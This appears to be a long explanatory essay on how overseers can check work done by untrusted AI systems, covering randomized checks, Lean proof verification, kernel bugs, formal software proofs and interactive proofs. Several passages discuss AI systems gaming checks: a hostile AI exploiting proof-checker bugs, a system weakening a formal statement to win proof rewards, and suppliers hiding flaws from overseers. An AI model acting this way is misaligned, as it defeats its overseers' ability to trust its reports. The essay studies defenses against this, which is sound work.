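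Finding a product therefore takes about n^(1/4) times as much work as checking it, ignoring constant factors. This ratio only doubles when the matrices become 16 times as wide. According to Maier, the theorem also guarantees that a method needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for every n from 2 up. For n = 1,000, that is only 2.8 million, slightly fewer than one round of Freivalds' check. This minimum exceeds the work in one round above about 1,300 rows, and the work in twenty rounds above about 207 million rows. At ordinary sizes, the check saves work because practical methods need far more operations than the theoretical minimum.

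### Using a program that is sometimes wrong

Freivalds' check can reject a wrong answer but can't repair it. In 1990 Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed how to get right answers from a program that is wrong on some inputs, without knowing which ones. Their simplest method applies to linear functions, for which f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y).

Suppose f multiplies a number by 7 and keeps the remainder after division by 101. A program P is supposed to compute f, but always returns 0 for the input 10, when the right answer is 70. To find f(10), the user picks a random number r from 0 to 100 and computes P(10 + r) − P(r), again keeping remainders. If r is 50, the program returns 16 for the input 60 and 47 for the input 50. The difference is −31, which leaves a remainder of 70 after division by 101.

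This works because r and x + r are each equally likely to be any input. If P is wrong on 1% of inputs, each of the two calls has a 1% chance of returning a wrong answer, so their difference is wrong at most 2% of the time. The user can repeat the procedure with five independent values of r and take the majority answer. The majority can be wrong only if at least three of the five differences are wrong, and the chance of that is less than one in ten thousand.

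A program may be right on almost every input and wrong on exactly the ones that matter. Self-correction gives the same assurance for every input, because the user never has to query the program directly on the input of interest. However, the program P has to be a fixed function. If P stored the first query while answering the second, it could subtract one from the other to find the input of interest, then adjust its reply. The user therefore needs to limit the program's capabilities, for example by restarting it between queries.

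The user also needs to know that P is mostly right. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld's test picks random x and y and checks whether P(x) + P(y) = P(x + y). They proved that a program that nearly always passes must agree with some linear function on nearly all inputs. That function could still be the wrong one, such as multiplication by 8, so the user also applies the correction to the input 1 and checks that the result is 7.

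Later work extended self-correction from linear functions to polynomials. Self-correction requires a way to recover the answer to one question from the answers to randomly chosen others, and there is no obvious way to do this for a question such as whether a business should open a second shop.

### Wentworth and Christiano on delegated work

John Wentworth thinks people overestimate how often checking is easier than doing, because they mostly delegate work that happens to be easy to check. In 2022 he gave a counterexample: writing a program that halts. This is easy to do, since the program can just print "hello" and stop, but Turing proved that no procedure can determine for every program whether it halts.

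Alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that a customer doesn't have to judge arbitrary programs. Someone who orders a pile of sand at least six inches tall and receives one only slightly taller can ask for a taller pile instead of looking for a better ruler. Similarly, a customer who can't tell whether a program halts can send it back. The overseer who approves only programs with a proof of safety follows the same policy.

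How hard an answer is to check can depend on what the supplier hands over with it. Multiplying two 500-digit primes is easy, but someone given only the product would find it very hard to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. The person who made the number knows the factors and can supply them as a certificate. In complexity theory, checking normally means checking with a certificate, whereas Wentworth's customer receives the program with no explanation of why it halts.

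Wentworth objected that a customer might not realise that something should be returned. A hostile supplier would look for work that fools both the customer and the customer's tests. Christiano agreed that it is very hard to tell whether code has a security hole, since a defender has to check everywhere an attacker could have hidden one. But he argued that a hole is usually easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out, and that AI systems could point holes out. He asked for an example of a vulnerability that is still hard to confirm after someone has described it. Wentworth answered that people would mostly fail to notice such cases even if they were common, so the lack of known examples is only weak evidence that they are rare.

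In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth identifies whether checking an answer is generally easier than finding it as the main source of his disagreements with Christiano about AI. He expects that if he thoroughly researched an item in his house, such as his keyboard, carpet or refrigerator, he would usually find a flaw that makes his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to avoid. Because buyers don't notice such flaws, manufacturers have little reason to fix them. He expects people who delegate AI safety research to AI systems to get results that are bad in similarly unobvious ways.

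In the discussion below the essay, he argues that most real problems are not in NP. To put the choice of a refrigerator into NP, he would have to write down a test that a refrigerator passes only if it is the best one for him by his long-term values, and he doesn't know how to do that. If an AI gave him a proof that a certain refrigerator was best, he couldn't tell whether the proof described his values correctly. In another example, a hundred workers each make one part of an expensive product that fails if any part is faulty. If he makes one of the parts and the product fails, he still can't tell whether his part was faulty.

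His example of contracted code is closer to what an overseer of AI would face. A contractor delivers a large piece of software, and the customer wants to know that it does what they intended and has no security holes. Tools exist for proving this, but he argues that stating the requirements formally can take as much work as writing the code, even for a customer who fully understands them.

One reader replied that Wentworth was using "problem" in two senses. Counting the solutions of a 3-SAT puzzle is probably outside NP, but anyone can describe a slow way to do it. For the refrigerator, nobody can describe any computation, fast or slow, that would give the answer. The objection seems right to me about the terminology, but it doesn't refute Wentworth's practical point.

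He lacks a specification. To write one, he would need to predict consequences, such as how the refrigerator will behave over ten years in his kitchen, and to know his own preferences. A fast check doesn't give him that prediction or that knowledge.

In 2022, Jan Leike, who was then helping to lead alignment research at OpenAI, argued that evaluating is easier than generating in many fields besides mathematics. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they couldn't play in themselves, reviewers can assess research with less work than it took to do, and shoppers can tell which of two smartphones is better without being able to build either. If the same is true of alignment research, people could have AI systems do the research and judge the results themselves.

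Leike and Wentworth draw opposite conclusions from nearly identical examples, a smartphone and a refrigerator, because Leike compares the effort of judging a product with the effort of making it, while Wentworth asks how many flaws the judge misses. Freivalds' check and a shopper's judgment are both quick, but only Freivalds' check has a known bound on how often it misses an error. Another reader of Wentworth's essay pointed out that a shopper only needs a refrigerator worth its price, not the best one possible. That is a good reply when the stakes are low, but an overseer looking for a deliberately hidden flaw can't settle for being right on average.

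### Claims about every input

Christiano's point about security holes depends on the kind of claim the overseer has to check. Suppose a program takes a 64-bit number as input, and someone claims that a particular number makes it do harm. That number is the certificate, because the overseer can run the program on it in isolation and look at the result. The overseer needs to predict consequences only well enough to recognise the harm.

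The claim that the program does no harm on any input has no such obvious certificate. Checking it directly means trying all 2⁶⁴ inputs, which would take about 585 years at a billion inputs a second. With 128-bit inputs, it would take about 10²² years.

Random tests can miss rare harmful inputs. If three million random inputs cause no harm, the overseer can be 95% confident that fewer than one input in a million is harmful. But if there are 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, as many as 18 trillion could still be harmful. If the program misbehaves only on one secret password, random testing will almost certainly miss it. Freivalds' check can catch a single wrong entry among a million because any error changes the result for at least half of the possible coin tosses. Programs in general have no structure that makes one bad input affect so many tests.

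The question of whether a program avoids harm on every input is in the complexity class coNP if the input length is fixed and the running time is limited. When the answer to a coNP question is "no", there is a short certificate that proves it, in this case the harmful input. Most complexity theorists believe that some coNP questions have no short certificate for a "yes", though nobody has proved it. If inputs can be of any length and programs can run forever, the question becomes undecidable.

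Some individual programs are still easy to certify. For example, a calculator's short code is enough to show that it has no instruction for reaching a network, so it can't send an email whatever the user types. For other programs, an overseer can check each answer separately, as Freivalds' verifier does, without establishing that the program is always right. This works only if the overseer can check each answer before anyone relies on it.

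A reader of the exchange between Wentworth and Christiano raised a related difficulty. An AI reviewer points out a flaw, the programmers fix it, and the cycle repeats. The overseer wants to know when no flaws remain. If the reviewer eventually stops pointing out flaws, that is reassuring only if it could have found any remaining flaw and would have reported it, which requires a belief about its abilities and an assumption about its incentives.

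Claims about strategies can be even harder to check. To confirm that White can force checkmate in three moves, a verifier needs a good answer to every reply by Black. If Black has about 30 legal replies each time, there are up to 900 lines of play to check. For checkmate in ten moves, there are up to about 20 trillion. An overseer has the same kind of problem when checking whether a plan will stay safe whatever anyone else does and however the system responds to them.

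### The complexity results of autumn 2026

AI systems settled two questions related to P versus NP in autumn 2026, though P versus NP itself was still open at the end of November. The first concerned the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Cook describes in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (2026) as the conjecture that satisfiability problems take exponential time in the worst case. For 3-SAT, this means that for some number c greater than 1, every method needs at least cⁿ steps on some puzzles with n variables.

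Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the hypothesis. The exponent o(n) grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n, so for any c greater than 1, the algorithm takes fewer than cⁿ steps once n is large enough. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on October 16 in 14 million tokens of output, without human input. OpenAI reached a similar result independently.

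Anthropic's algorithm also counts the solutions, and a count of zero proves that a puzzle has none. In principle, an overseer can therefore use the algorithm to check claims about every input, by translating a program into a puzzle whose solutions correspond to harmful inputs and checking that the count is zero.

The running time is still far from polynomial, and the advantage appears only on puzzles too large for any computer to store. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the faster form of OpenAI's version simply tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses. The refutation therefore changes what theorists can assume about the worst case, but doesn't help anyone solve a puzzle today.

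The second question was whether two classes of algebraic problems, VP and VNP, are the same. The determinant of a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) is ad − bc, and its permanent is ad + bc. For larger n-by-n matrices, both add up every product that takes one entry from each row and each column, but the determinant gives half of the products a minus sign. These signs make it possible to compute the determinant quickly. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that no circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a number of steps polynomial in n.

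Anthropic and OpenAI both published proofs of Valiant's conjecture on November 23. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic's bound on circuit size grows like exp((log n)^(4/3)), and OpenAI's like exp((log n)^(5/4)). Any fixed power nᵏ equals exp(k log n), so both bounds eventually exceed every polynomial. They are still well below the roughly 2ⁿ steps of the best known method.

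Theorists had regarded Valiant's conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. But it covers only circuits that add and multiply, whereas P includes anything a computer can do in polynomial time. Aaronson had lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, then raised it to 96% after the proofs of Valiant's conjecture.

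### When an overseer needs finding to be hard

An overseer who can check answers quickly doesn't usually need them to be hard to find. If someone proved P = NP and found a fast method for 3-SAT, a verifier could still check a solution by reading the clauses once, and the overseer could find solutions without asking an untrusted system. The overseer could also quickly check claims about every input of a fixed length, such as the claim that none is harmful, because a fast method for finding harmful inputs would also show when there were none.

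Cryptography is the exception because it relies on a capability bound, an assumption about what the system can't do. Suppose an overseer signs each approved version of a system's software with a secret key, and the computer won't run any version without a valid signature. Anyone can check a signature quickly, but the arrangement protects the overseer only if the system can't forge one. Some methods that check a claim through a dialogue with the prover depend on similar assumptions.

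The cryptographer Nicky Mouha told Basu and Sabin (2026) for *AI's assault on the impossible* that if P = NP, almost all cryptography would be breakable in theory, though not necessarily in practice. A proof of P ≠ NP wouldn't prove digital signatures safe, because it would only show that some problems in NP are hard in the worst case. A forger only has to solve the particular problems that the signatures use, and those might still be easy.

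No AI system had publicly broken a widely used encryption method by late November 2026. Aaronson wrote that several reliable sources had made him virtually certain that the AI companies had unpublished results in cryptography, though he was much less confident about what those results were. People trust today's digital signatures largely because mathematicians have tried for decades to forge them and failed. Their failure is weaker evidence that forgery is beyond an AI system that can solve problems they could not.

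## Machine-checked proofs

A proof can settle a claim about infinitely many cases without anyone testing them. For example, n² + n is even for every whole number n, because it equals n(n + 1) and either n or n + 1 is even. A proof can therefore certify claims such as "this program never writes outside its own memory". But proofs can contain mistakes, and someone reading a long proof by a cleverer author could easily miss one. Mathematicians and engineers use programs called proof assistants to catch these mistakes.

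### How a proof assistant works

In a proof assistant, people write statements and proofs in a formal language that a computer can check. The most popular one among mathematicians is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced at Microsoft in 2013. Hales (2026) reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that Lean's shared library, Mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems, any of which a new proof can cite.

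A user first writes the statement to be proved. A person or an AI then supplies a proof of any length. A small program called the kernel checks the proof and accepts it only if every step follows from the rules of logic and earlier results.

In Lean, a proof that P implies Q is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. Suppose f is a proof that P implies Q, and g is a proof that Q implies R. To prove that P implies R, an author can write a function that takes any proof h of P and returns g(f(h)). Lean's kernel checks this from the inside out. Since f accepts proofs of P and h is one, f(h) is a proof of Q. Since g accepts proofs of Q, g(f(h)) is a proof of R. The kernel would reject f(g(h)), because g doesn't accept proofs of P. It checks longer proofs by the same rules.

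The AI writes the proof and the kernel checks it, so nobody has to predict what the AI will write. Kleppmann argues in *Prediction* (2025) that writing proofs is one of the best uses for language models, because when a model makes something up, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. Langley adds in *We have proof automation now* (2026) that once the statement is right, it matters only that a proof exists, not what it contains, although a complicated proof can use up the checker's memory.

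### Code that arrives with a proof

In 1997 George Necula, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed a similar arrangement for software in the paper *Proof-Carrying Code*. A computer's owner publishes a safety policy, for example that programs may read only from a certain block of memory. A stranger who sends the computer a program also sends a proof that the program obeys the policy.

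The receiving computer works out what must be true for each of the program's instructions to be allowed. For example, if an instruction reads item i from a list of 100, i must be between 0 and 99 whenever the program reaches that instruction. A small checker then tests whether the proof establishes all these conditions.

The computer derives the conditions to be proved from the code it receives, so an attacker gains nothing by attaching a proof about a different program. If someone alters the program on the way, the computer rejects it unless the proof is still valid for the altered version, in which case that version also obeys the policy.

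Necula and his adviser Peter Lee had already tried the idea on packet filters, short programs that sort network traffic inside an operating system. The sender does the hard work of finding the proof, but whoever writes the policy has to predict which actions would do harm. For example, a filter that reads only permitted memory can still throw away the wrong packets.

Formal proofs were rare for a long time because they took so much work to write. According to Hales, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took roughly 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (September 2026) presented a proof of 13 million lines that the company's model Claude had written in 11 days.

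### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

On November 20, 2026, the number theorist Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had obtained from Anthropic's models. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and implies that the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as if they had been placed at random. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 modules, with no conventional paper to explain the argument. Someone who read one line a second for eight hours a day would need nearly 600 days to finish.

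A day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities expressed full confidence in the proof. Their statement answers four questions that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had set out the week before in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his blog Xena.

Buzzard first asks whether the formal statement matches the theorem people have in mind. His example looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean, zero is a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as a statement, though nobody can prove it.

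Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had vetted. The statement is roughly that if the zeta function ζ(s) equals 0 at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. Mathematicians have long known that the negative even integers are zeros of the function. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires functions to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one by convention and the statement excludes that point.

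Most statements are longer. For example, to understand the statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom Math verified in October 2026, a reader has to check about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who had carefully checked all the definitions for the 26 exceptional groups. He thinks Axiom's success in proving the statement is the strongest evidence that it is right. The proof is reasonable evidence against accidental errors, because a mistake in a definition often makes a theorem false, as in the Fermat example. It is weaker evidence that an author hasn't chosen definitions that make the theorem easy to prove.

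The Lean code released with a paper sometimes doesn't state the paper's main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Buzzard counts 290 results that came with Lean code. For about 38 of these, the code does not state the main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper.

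The code must then compile, meaning that Lean can turn the whole library into detailed proofs for the kernel. This can require a very large computer. Buzzard ran out of memory when he tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and succeeded only after the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof and obtained the same exported file.

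An overseer also needs to know that the library proves the statement the experts vetted. Lean lets authors define their own notation, so a line may not mean what it appears to mean. The Lean community wrote a separate file that states the Riemann hypothesis using only Mathlib, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's library proves exactly that statement. An author could also cheat by adding the hypothesis as an axiom, which would reduce the proof to one line. Sutherland (2026) ruled this out in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* by listing the axioms the proof uses, which are Lean's three standard axioms.

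Buzzard's last question is whether the proof is valid. Lean code can run other programs while it compiles, so a hostile author could tamper with the kernel or its results. The community therefore exported the finished proof as a data file, which contains nothing for the computer to run, and gave that file to several checkers. The checker nanoda accepted it in 27 minutes 42 seconds on 80 processor threads. Another, con-leche, took 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads. The version that came with Lean could not check the file because it didn't support one type of definition in the proof, so Sutherland used a newer version.

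The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as code written to trick the user. Someone who follows its advice doesn't need to assume anything about the AI's incentives, because the recommended checks are meant to work even if the AI tries to cheat.

A Lean proof may not follow the argument in its accompanying paper, and none of the four questions covers this. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, does not correspond to its written proof, so the kernel's approval gives no assurance about the written version. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem. An overseer can avoid this difficulty by relying only on the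 formal statement, if people can understand it.

### Bugs in the kernel

The kernel is part of the trusted base, and a single error in it can ruin the guarantee. If the kernel accepts one contradiction, an author can prove anything, because every statement follows from a contradiction.

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with the help of AI. The conjecture is that repeatedly halving a positive whole number when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd, eventually leads to 1. Lean's kernel failed to check part of a certain kind of nested definition, so it accepted the disproof. De Moura (2026) reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that his team had a fix ready an hour after receiving the bug report.

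Nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote separately in another programming language, had also accepted the disproof. It checked the part that the official kernel skipped, but it had a different bug, and the proof exploited both bugs. Nanoda's bug had been fixed a week earlier, but the check used an older version of Nanoda.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (July 30, 2026), Paulson wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported several such cases. A researcher at OpenAI had used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to find more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and the independent checker nanoda caught every one. But a second checker helps only if its bugs differ from the kernel's. The checker lean4lean shared the Collatz bug because its developer had copied that part of the design from the official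 kernel.

Errors outside Lean's kernel can also mislead people. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, Ilunga (2026) used a bug in how Lean splits up text to make a nonsensical proof appear on screen as a checked theorem. The bug did not affect the kernel. Sutherland compiled the Riemann proof with Lean 4.33.1, which has this bug, so the separate checks on the exported file added assurance.

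The Lean developers' main response was to prove that a checker is correct. Joachim Breitner supervised Claude as it wrote the checker con-leche and its correctness proof. According to de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, the proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, which is a way to interpret all of it as true statements about sets. No such interpretation makes 0 = 1 true, so con-leche can't accept a proof that 0 = 1.

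This guarantee assumes that the set theory, which is standard set theory plus some very large infinite sets, is consistent. Benjamin Werner and Mario Carneiro had already shown that Lean's logic is consistent if and only if a set theory of this kind is. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) proved that the two systems also yield the same theorems about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers.

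The guarantee also assumes that Lean's compiler, which turns con-leche into a running program, works correctly. To rely less on this assumption, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking method. Any fault in Lean's compiler is unlikely to also be in Rust's.

The verification is somewhat circular because the official Lean kernel checked the proof about con-leche. A bug in that kernel could have let a faulty proof through, but this would lead to a false theorem only if con-leche also had an error that an author could exploit. Anthropic's models wrote both con-leche and the Riemann proof, but this matters less because nanoda also accepted the Riemann proof.

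### Whether an AI would exploit a bug

In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) calls it a theoretical worry that an AI might secretly exploit a kernel bug. He has not seen an AI agent try this without being explicitly asked to, and he dismisses the apparent counterexamples as publicity stunts. He wanted verified checkers mainly because AI had become so good at finding these bugs.

In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) thought that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly use the problems with Lean's kernel and logic to prove a false statement until developers fixed them. He saw no sign that this was happening. He noted that no AI result with a Lean proof had yet been retracted, while several without one had, and he bet that the Riemann proof would stand.

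Breitner and Aaronson agree about what AI systems have done so far. Breitner's observation supports an assumption about the incentives of current systems, which may not hold for later ones. Aaronson's warning is about what AI systems could do, and the best answer to it is a checker that never accepts an invalid proof, whatever the proof's author wants. The lack of retractions is weaker evidence, since a successful deception would not lead to a retraction until somebody noticed it.

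Hales, who led the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, values mathematics most for its consistency and its reliability in support of science. He raises the question of Lean's reliability at a time when some mathematicians are planning for a trillion lines of AI-written proof. Because new proofs cite old ones, a false theorem in a shared library could introduce errors into many others. But people can keep the exported files and check them again whenever someone finds a bug or writes a better checker, so a deception would have to get past those later checks too. Rechecking is a real advantage in pure mathematics, where a false theorem usually does little harm in the meantime, but it helps less if an overseer has already relied on a faulty proof and run a dangerous program.

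### Proofs about software

The best-known proof about a program covers seL4, the core of an operating system. It shows that about 8,700 lines of C code do exactly what their specification requires for every input (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026, *The proof is in the spec*). The proof took about 20 person-years. According to Langley, the seL4 team spent about ten times as long on proofs as on designing and writing the system, and wrote more than 20 lines of proof for each line of C.

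In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem published proofs for 123 open-source libraries, which are code that other programs use. The project began with existing fuzz tests, which run a library on many random inputs and check for crashes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

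Each fuzz test already implied a specification, because its author had decided what counted as a failure. The researchers turned these tests into formal statements about every input, Claude wrote the proofs, and the kernel of the proof assistant Rocq checked them. *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news article from OpenNET, reports about 180 million lines of proof and several hundred bugs found.

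EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that 239 single-threaded test programs will exit normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs apply to programs running on a mathematical model of the Linux operating system and a RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory.

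The whole project took only a few weeks, compared with 20 person-years for seL4. But the seL4 proof establishes that the system does what it should, whereas a library could pass Anthropic's test and still return a wrong answer every time, as long as it didn't crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that such logic bugs break unstated rules about how software should behave and rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect.

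Anthropic and Theorem acknowledge that most people also run these libraries on other processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof about a complete program for x86, the type of processor in most PCs. The proof assumes one particular processor model, an operating system that never refuses certain requests for memory, and no outside interference. The proven statement also holds if the program crashes during startup.

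Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) went beyond proving the absence of crashes. In *AlphaProof Code*, they used AI agents to verify the main software library of the messaging service Signal. They proved properties including authentication and forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, but people need to read and trust only about 26,000 lines, which contain the specifications and a description of how the processor behaves. Those lines still make a long and difficult document.

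### Writing the right specification

Suppose an overseer asks an AI for a program that sorts a list, with a proof that its output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this specification. The overseer can add that the output must contain the same items as the input, but the program might still take a year to finish or send a copy of the list to a stranger, unless the specification rules those out too. The overseer therefore has to foresee each way the result could go wrong.

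Even experts find it hard to decide what to require. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of a queue that several parts of a program use at once. Before proving that it works, somebody has to decide whether items must come out in the order they went in, whether the computer can run out of memory, and which operations another part of the program can interrupt.

A mistake in a specification can go unnoticed for years. Symbolic Software (2026), in a dispute with the verification company Cryspen, reported that Cryspen's formal specification of a new encryption standard computed a different function from the one in the official document. The error dated from the first version, in August 2024. Cryspen's files also included an instruction for the proof assistant to assume that the code matched the specification, so the kernel never checked whether it did.

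An overseer could ask the AI to write the specification too, but then the kernel no longer protects against an AI that cheats. Tolmach and Klaus point out that a system rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement. In one experiment they describe, researchers gave AI systems the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). One system translated this into Lean with x as a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became a provable theorem.

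In one study, an AI agent wrote formal versions of graduate-level mathematical statements. Lean accepted 89.5% of them as well formed, but only 60.5% had the intended meaning. The overseer therefore has to check the specification without the help of Lean's kernel, and usually can't prove that it is right, because what people want has no formal version to compare it with.

The description of the program can be wrong as well. Tolmach and Klaus report that when researchers asked Claude to describe how the database etcd keeps its copies in agreement, it essentially reproduced a textbook version from a published paper. A proof about that version would have shown little about etcd. The teams that verified Signal and the 123 libraries avoided this problem by working directly on the compiled code.

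A verified program can still fail because of other software or hardware. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes random tests of a data-compression program verified in Lean. According to the post as quoted on jmason.ie (2026), 105 million runs found no memory errors in the program's own code, but the tests did find two bugs outside the part that the proofs covered, one of them in the software that Lean programs need to run.

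Proofs about code normally assume that memory keeps its contents until a program writes to it. In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed that by repeatedly reading the same rows of a memory chip, a program could change bits in neighbouring rows that it had no permission to write to. A correct proof that a program never writes outside its own memory could therefore still have failed to protect the rest of the computer. The model of memory used in a proof can include this effect, but only after someone has discovered it.

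Proofs about a program also don't cover how people use it. The proofs about Signal don't stop anyone from sending a secret to the wrong person, and a proof that a program designs molecules to a given specification would not show that one of them is a poison. Proofs about the physical world need a model of that world, which is much harder to write than a model of a processor.

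## Interactive proofs with a single untrusted prover

In an interactive proof, the verifier exchanges messages with the prover and chooses its questions at random so that the prover can't prepare for them. This sometimes lets the verifier check a claim whose written proof would be too long to read, whereas a proof assistant's kernel has to read the whole proof. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985, and László Babai introduced it independently the same year.

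An interactive proof must be complete and sound. Completeness means that an honest prover can get the verifier to accept a true claim. Soundness means that no prover can get the verifier to accept a false claim with more than a small stated probability.

### The sum-check protocol

Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised the sum-check protocol around 1990. It lets a verifier check the sum of a polynomial over a huge number of inputs while evaluating the polynomial only once. The verifier and the prover calculate modulo a prime number, 97 in this example, keeping only the remainder after dividing by it.

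Let g(x, y) = xy + 2x + 3. If x and y can each be 0 or 1, g has the values 3, 3, 5 and 6, which add up to 17. An honest prover who claims this total can convince the verifier as follows:

1. The prover adds up g over both values of y but leaves x as an unknown, X. This gives g(X, 0) + g(X, 1) = 5X + 6, and the prover sends that line to the verifier.
2. The verifier checks that the line's values at 0 and 1, which are 6 and 11, add up to 17. It then picks a random number from 0 to 96, say 10, where the line has the value 56. The prover now has to show that g(10, 0) + g(10, 1) = 56.
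3. The prover sends g(10, Y) = 10Y + 23. The verifier checks that 23 + 33 = 56 and picks a second random number, say 4, where this line has the value 63.
4. The verifier works out g(10, 4) for itself, gets 63, and accepts.

Suppose the prover claims that the total is 18. The verifier would reject the true line, 5X + 6, because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 17, so the prover has to send a different line, such as 4X + 7, whose values 7 and 11 add up to 18. Two different lines agree at no more than one of the 97 points, and these two agree only at X = 1. If the verifier picks 10, the false line gives 47 and the true line gives 56, so the prover has to defend a second false claim, that g(10, 0) + g(10, 1) = 47. It might send Y + 23, which agrees with the true line, 10Y + 23, only at Y = 0. If the verifier then picks 4, the prover's line gives 27, but the verifier calculates that g(10, 4) is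 63 and rejects the claim.

The verifier accepts a false claim only if it happens to pick the point where the two lines agree in at least one of the two rounds. The chance of this is at most 1/97 in each round, so the total error is at most 2/97, or about 2%. If the verifier runs the protocol five times with new random numbers and accepts only if every run succeeds, the chance of error falls below one in 200 million.

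This bound holds for every strategy the prover could use, even if the prover has unlimited computing power and knows exactly how the protocol works. By choosing which false line to send, the prover can choose which random number would let it escape detection, but there can't be more than one such number. The verifier doesn't need to predict which false line the prover will send or assume anything about what the prover wants.

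However, the verifier's random numbers must be unpredictable. A prover who knew that the first number would be 1 could falsely claim 18, send 4X + 7, and answer truthfully from then on, because this line and the correct one both equal 11 at X = 1. Freivalds' check depends on the same assumption.

### Claims without a short certificate

With 100 variables, the sum has 2¹⁰⁰ terms, or about 10³⁰, but the protocol takes only 100 rounds. It can check that a 3-SAT puzzle has no solution, a claim for which nobody knows a certificate that is always short. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the clause "x is true, or y is true, or z is false" becomes the polynomial 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y)z, which equals 1 when the clause holds and 0 when it doesn't. The product of the polynomials for all the clauses equals 1 for each solution and 0 for every other input, so its sum over all inputs is the number of solutions.

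Suppose the puzzle has 100 variables and 400 clauses. The parties need a prime larger than 2¹⁰⁰, so that a positive number of solutions can't be a multiple of it. The prover's messages are now curves instead of lines, and two different polynomials of degree d can agree at up to d points. The verifier still accepts a false count with probability less than one in 10²⁶. It reads at most 1,300 coefficients in total and evaluates the product once.

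A written certificate that replaced this conversation would have to include the prover's reply to every question the verifier might ask. That would mean 97 different lines for the second round of the small example, and more than 2¹⁰⁰ curves for the second round alone of the puzzle. The verifier needs only a few of these replies because the prover doesn't know which ones it will ask for.

Adi Shamir soon extended the method to every question in the class PSPACE, which contains the questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE also contains every question that has an interactive proof, so the two classes are the same, a result written as IP = PSPACE. The class includes questions about winning strategies in games of limited length. In principle, a strong chess player could therefore convince a weak one that White can force checkmate in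 ten moves, even if the weak player couldn't find the moves and didn't examine 20 trillion lines of play.

### Provers that can do the work

Even an honest prover would have to add up about 10³⁰ terms to write its first message about the puzzle. Theorists often called the prover Merlin and assumed he had unlimited computing power, which no AI system has. The early protocols required such a prover even for problems that a computer can solve easily.

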